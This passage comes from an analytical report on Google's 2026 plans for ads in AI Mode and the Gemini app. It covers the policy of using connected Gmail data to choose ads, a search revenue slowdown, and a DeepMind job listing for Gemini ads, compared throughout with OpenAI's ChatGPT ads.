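The exception is Personal Intelligence, a feature that connects a person's Google accounts to the company's AI products to make their answers more personal. Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026) says that Google still doesn't use Gmail, Drive or Photos content for targeted ads by default. It may do so if the person connects those apps to an eligible service.

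Suppose someone has a hotel booking in Gmail for a golf trip to Scotland in November. If they ask AI Mode for golf shoes without having connected Gmail, Google can match an ad to the question. If they have connected it, AI Mode might work out that they need waterproof shoes before the trip and recommend a pair. Under the new policy, Google could also use what it learned from the booking to choose an ad, perhaps for waterproof shoes with fast delivery or for a golf shop near the hotel.

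The policy permits this, but it does not show that Google has done it. Bonnett (2026), in *Google Can Now Use Your Photos And Drive Data*, reports only that the change "could allow" data from connected apps to influence ads.

Google's rule is stricter than OpenAI's in one way, because users have to connect their email before it can affect their ads, whereas OpenAI turns on personalisation from past chats by default in most countries. But people connect their email to get better answers, and many will not realise that this may also change their ads. An inbox can also reveal more than a chat history, because it contains receipts, travel plans and messages from other people, who have not consented.

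This change is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's argument than the earlier ads in AI Mode, because it lets Google use the kind of personal knowledge he associated with an assistant to choose ads in a search product. Google could have preserved his distinction by letting AI Mode use the inbox only for answers, but it changed the policy to allow its use for ads as well.

### Slower growth in search

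Twelve days later, on 28 October, Alphabet reported its third-quarter results. Search revenue rose 12% from a year earlier to $63.25 billion, after growing 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. These figures come from Le Fil IA's *Face au mur des dépenses, Google va afficher de la publicité* (2026), an automated summary of an article from the French technology site Next INpact. Alphabet's total revenue rose 25% to $127.6 billion, but net profit fell from $35 billion to $26.2 billion.

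Alphabet told investors that a large increase in the use of AI Mode had held back search revenue because of "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". In *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, Rijo (2026) treats this as one of several reasons for the slowdown, while Le Fil IA presents it as Schindler's only explanation.

A popular product can reduce revenue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thousand ordinary searches earn Google $50 and a thousand questions in AI Mode earn $30. If a fifth of all searches move to AI Mode, average revenue falls to $46 per thousand, and Google needs about 9% more searches to earn what it did before. AI Mode may bring some of those extra searches, since people can ask follow-up questions, but Google also has to pay for the computing behind each answer.

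If search revenue had grown by 17% again, it would have been about $2.8 billion higher for the quarter. That is almost as much as ChatGPT's ads would earn in a year at the rate they reached after Cyber Monday. AI Mode may account for only part of the shortfall, and growth might have slowed without it. But Google had a lot of money at stake in AI Mode, and its stated solution was to expand ads there "to more users and more queries".

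As part of this, Schindler announced that the ads, which Google had been testing in the United States, would now appear worldwide. Google said people in the American tests had found the ads relevant, which is some evidence that users did not mind them. However, people can find an ad relevant and still trust the answer above it less, so this does not address Hassabis's concern.

In January, Hassabis said that Google felt no immediate pressure over ads in its assistant. By October, the company was under some pressure in search. Revenue was still growing quickly by most companies' standards, and nothing suggests that Google needed money from the Gemini app to pay its bills, but waiting to put ads in the app was becoming more expensive.

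One reason was the app's growth. Alphabet said in October that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Some of their questions would otherwise have gone to Google Search. When someone asks the Gemini app which golf shoes to buy, Google earns nothing from ads, whereas the same question in Search might have brought in a few ad clicks. As more people use the app this way, Google loses more revenue by keeping it ad-free.

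Ads in the app would not have replaced much of that money at first. If Google earned as much per user as OpenAI does, roughly $2.50 to $3 a year, a billion users would bring in at most $3 billion, about 1% of Google's 2025 advertising revenue. Google might well earn more per user, because it already has the advertisers and the tools to measure sales, but the app could hardly have made up for a serious slowdown in search growth in 2026.

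### What the ads in AI Mode look like

Two weeks after the results, the search consultant Glenn Gabe posted two screenshots of an AI Mode conversation about FootJoy golf shoes. Rijo's article on the local retailer ads describes the screenshots in detail.

AI Mode had described a pair of waterproof shoes and then asked the user questions such as what width they needed and whether they preferred spikes. A block labelled "Sponsored" appeared directly below, showing four pairs of shoes with prices, discounts and ratings. Its heading, written in the assistant's voice, introduced the shoes as options from local retailers for someone "exploring these walking models", though only two of the four showed a location.

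The sources below the ads led to entries in Google's own product database rather than to shops or reviews. Clicking on one opened a panel with more ads, under the heading "Sponsored Stores". Another analyst counted four ad placements in a single response.

Rijo points out that people first saw the sponsored stores in March, well before Google's results showed a slowdown, so these ads don't appear to be a reaction to the disappointing quarter.

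AI Mode's ads resemble ChatGPT's. Both companies label the ads, put them below the answer, and use a model to write some of the text that introduces them. As far as the screenshots of the golf shoe conversation show, an advertiser could not pay to have AI Mode praise a shoe or criticise a competing one in its answer. That kind of praise and criticism made the chatbots in the book experiment so persuasive.

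The main difference is that Google sells more of the page. A ChatGPT user can avoid the ad by ignoring the box below the answer. On Google, the person looking for golf shoes would pass four sponsored products, then open what looked like a source and find more sponsored shops. Labels still help, but unpaid content is harder to find.

Google's AI also does more to create some of the ads. For example, it assembles the deals for Direct Offers, while ChatGPT's system starts from an existing ad. Google's approach could save a shopper money, but two people asking about the same shoes might get different offers, and neither would easily find out.

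AI Mode ended its answer by asking about width and spikes. A good shop assistant would ask the same things, but the user's replies also make the next set of ads more valuable. As with ChatGPT, outsiders can't tell whether ads influenced how Google designed those questions.

The golf shoe ads fit Hassabis's distinction well. The user had named a brand and a type of product, so the intent was clear, and Google showed relevant products. An ad in ordinary search results would have served much the same purpose. Ads become a problem in longer, more personal conversations, which AI Mode is designed to encourage, and when users connect their email.

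Rijo also writes, in the report on the Gemini app, that AI agents are coming to Search and that Google intends to make money from them later. If Google shows paid offers to an agent that finds and orders shoes for someone, the conflict of interest will be just as large even if Google calls the product a search engine.

### The job listing for ads in the Gemini app

By the end of November, Google DeepMind was hiring a director of engineering to lead work on ads in the Gemini app. *Google Ads Are Coming To Gemini* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the listing from a copy the Wayback Machine saved on 30 November. The job paid between $307,000 and $427,000 a year, plus shares and a target bonus of 30%.

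Google left little doubt about the purpose. The director would "bring advertising to the Gemini app", build the engineering organisation to do it, and set a technical strategy covering several years. The work would include:

- detecting when a user might want to buy something
- finding suitable ads and connecting them to an auction
- using AI to produce the ads' content
- delivering the ads quickly enough not to hold up the conversation

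These are largely the same steps that OpenAI described in October for ChatGPT's ads.

Google also asked for ads that were "worthy of user trust" and said commercial content should remain "clearly distinguishable". That is close to OpenAI's promise to label ads and keep them separate. But Google also wanted the director to rethink how commercial experiences work "natively" inside an assistant. Like OpenAI's plans for more native ads, this could make labels easier to miss. The passages Schwartz quotes contain no equivalent of answer independence, though companies don't normally make such promises to users in job listings.

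The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, an independent news organisation, brought the listing to wider attention. According to Dosi's (2026) summary of its report in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, Google wants to analyse conversations for commercial opportunities and would also use chat history to help choose ads. There was no launch date.

Using chat history would make the ads personalised, but the wording Schwartz quotes is less specific. It refers to a "multi-turn" assistant, which keeps track of several messages in a conversation, and to "contextually grounded" ads. Both terms would fit whether Google used only the current conversation or also drew on months of chats or a connected Gmail account.

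Dergarabedian (2026) reports in *Gemini sumará anuncios en sus chats* that Google changed the job title after the Bureau asked about it. The new title was director of monetisation for the app, but the technical duties stayed the same. "Monetisation" could also cover subscriptions or commissions, so the new title made the link to ads less obvious. The timing suggests that Google was uncomfortable with the attention, although a company may also rename a job to avoid announcing a product before it has decided to launch it.

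Dergarabedian goes too far in writing that the plan breaks Google's public privacy commitments. Google had not shown any ads in the Gemini app and had already rewritten its promise about Gmail, Drive and Photos in October. Dergarabedian also attributes the plan to a loss of revenue from traditional search, but Alphabet's search revenue was growing by 12%.

The financial magazine Barron's was more cautious. In the sentence Schwartz quotes, it took the listing as a sign that Google was planning ads for Gemini but warned that investors "might need to wait years to reap the rewards". This forecast is about profits, and Google could launch a small test much sooner.

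### How much a job listing proves

A job listing is better evidence of Google's intentions than an executive's remark that the company is "open-minded". Google had evidently approved a senior post, described the system it wanted and expected to hire a team. It seems to have had plans, though perhaps without a launch date.

The job listing does not show that Google had settled on a format, chosen which users would see ads or decided to launch them. Companies advertise jobs they never fill and start projects they later cancel. A director writing a multi-year strategy might also conclude that the first version should wait.

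OpenAI's timeline is a rough guide to how quickly Google could introduce ads in Gemini. OpenAI was looking for someone to lead its advertising team in September 2025 and began showing ads about five months later, in February 2026. Google could move faster because it already has advertisers, auctions and payment systems. It also has more to lose from a mistake, because a badly designed ad in Gemini could damage confidence in its other products.

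The listing doesn't contradict Hassabis's statement at Davos. He said in January that Google had no current plans, and the archived copy dates from ten months later. The listing also doesn't show that he changed his mind, since he was no longer running Google DeepMind by November.

### A reversal or careful preparation

The case for calling this a reversal rests mostly on money and timing. Google executives said in December and January that they had no plans to put ads in the Gemini app. Alphabet then told investors in October that AI Mode was earning less than ordinary search, and within five weeks Google DeepMind was hiring someone to put ads in the app. If Google had been waiting for evidence about trust, it might have cited some when it changed course, but it did not publish any.

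However, the order of events doesn't fit a sudden change very well. Schindler had raised the possibility in April, when search revenue had just grown 19%. Large companies also rarely create a senior post within a few weeks of a disappointing quarter. Google had probably been considering ads for much longer, as Adweek's sources suggested, and the slowdown may have made the project more urgent.

The listing is also roughly what one would expect if Google had followed Hassabis's advice. He had never ruled out ads in an assistant, and by late November Google had had more than nine months to watch OpenAI's experiment. Google was now hiring an engineer to work on such ads, with an emphasis on trust and on keeping them distinguishable, and had not yet tested them on the app's users.

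It is less clear what Google learned from watching OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue showed that companies would pay for ads in an assistant, but neither the revenue nor the growing audience showed whether users still trusted ChatGPT's advice. If those results were enough for Google to go ahead, it was relying more on evidence about the market than about trust.

Google was cautious about ads in the Gemini app, and on balance preparation is the better description of what it did there. That description fits AI Mode poorly, because Google was much less cautious with that product, which can answer many of the same questions. The company had ads in AI Mode before ChatGPT had them, expanded them after a weak quarter and allowed itself to use connected email to choose them.

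How Google designs any ads in the Gemini app will reveal more than when it launches them. Google would be acting consistently with the concerns Hassabis raised if it began with a small test, chose ads using only the current conversation, and published how the ads affected people's trust. If the first ads instead draw on past chats and connected inboxes, Google will be using the information he cited as the reason an assistant should be more careful than a search engine.
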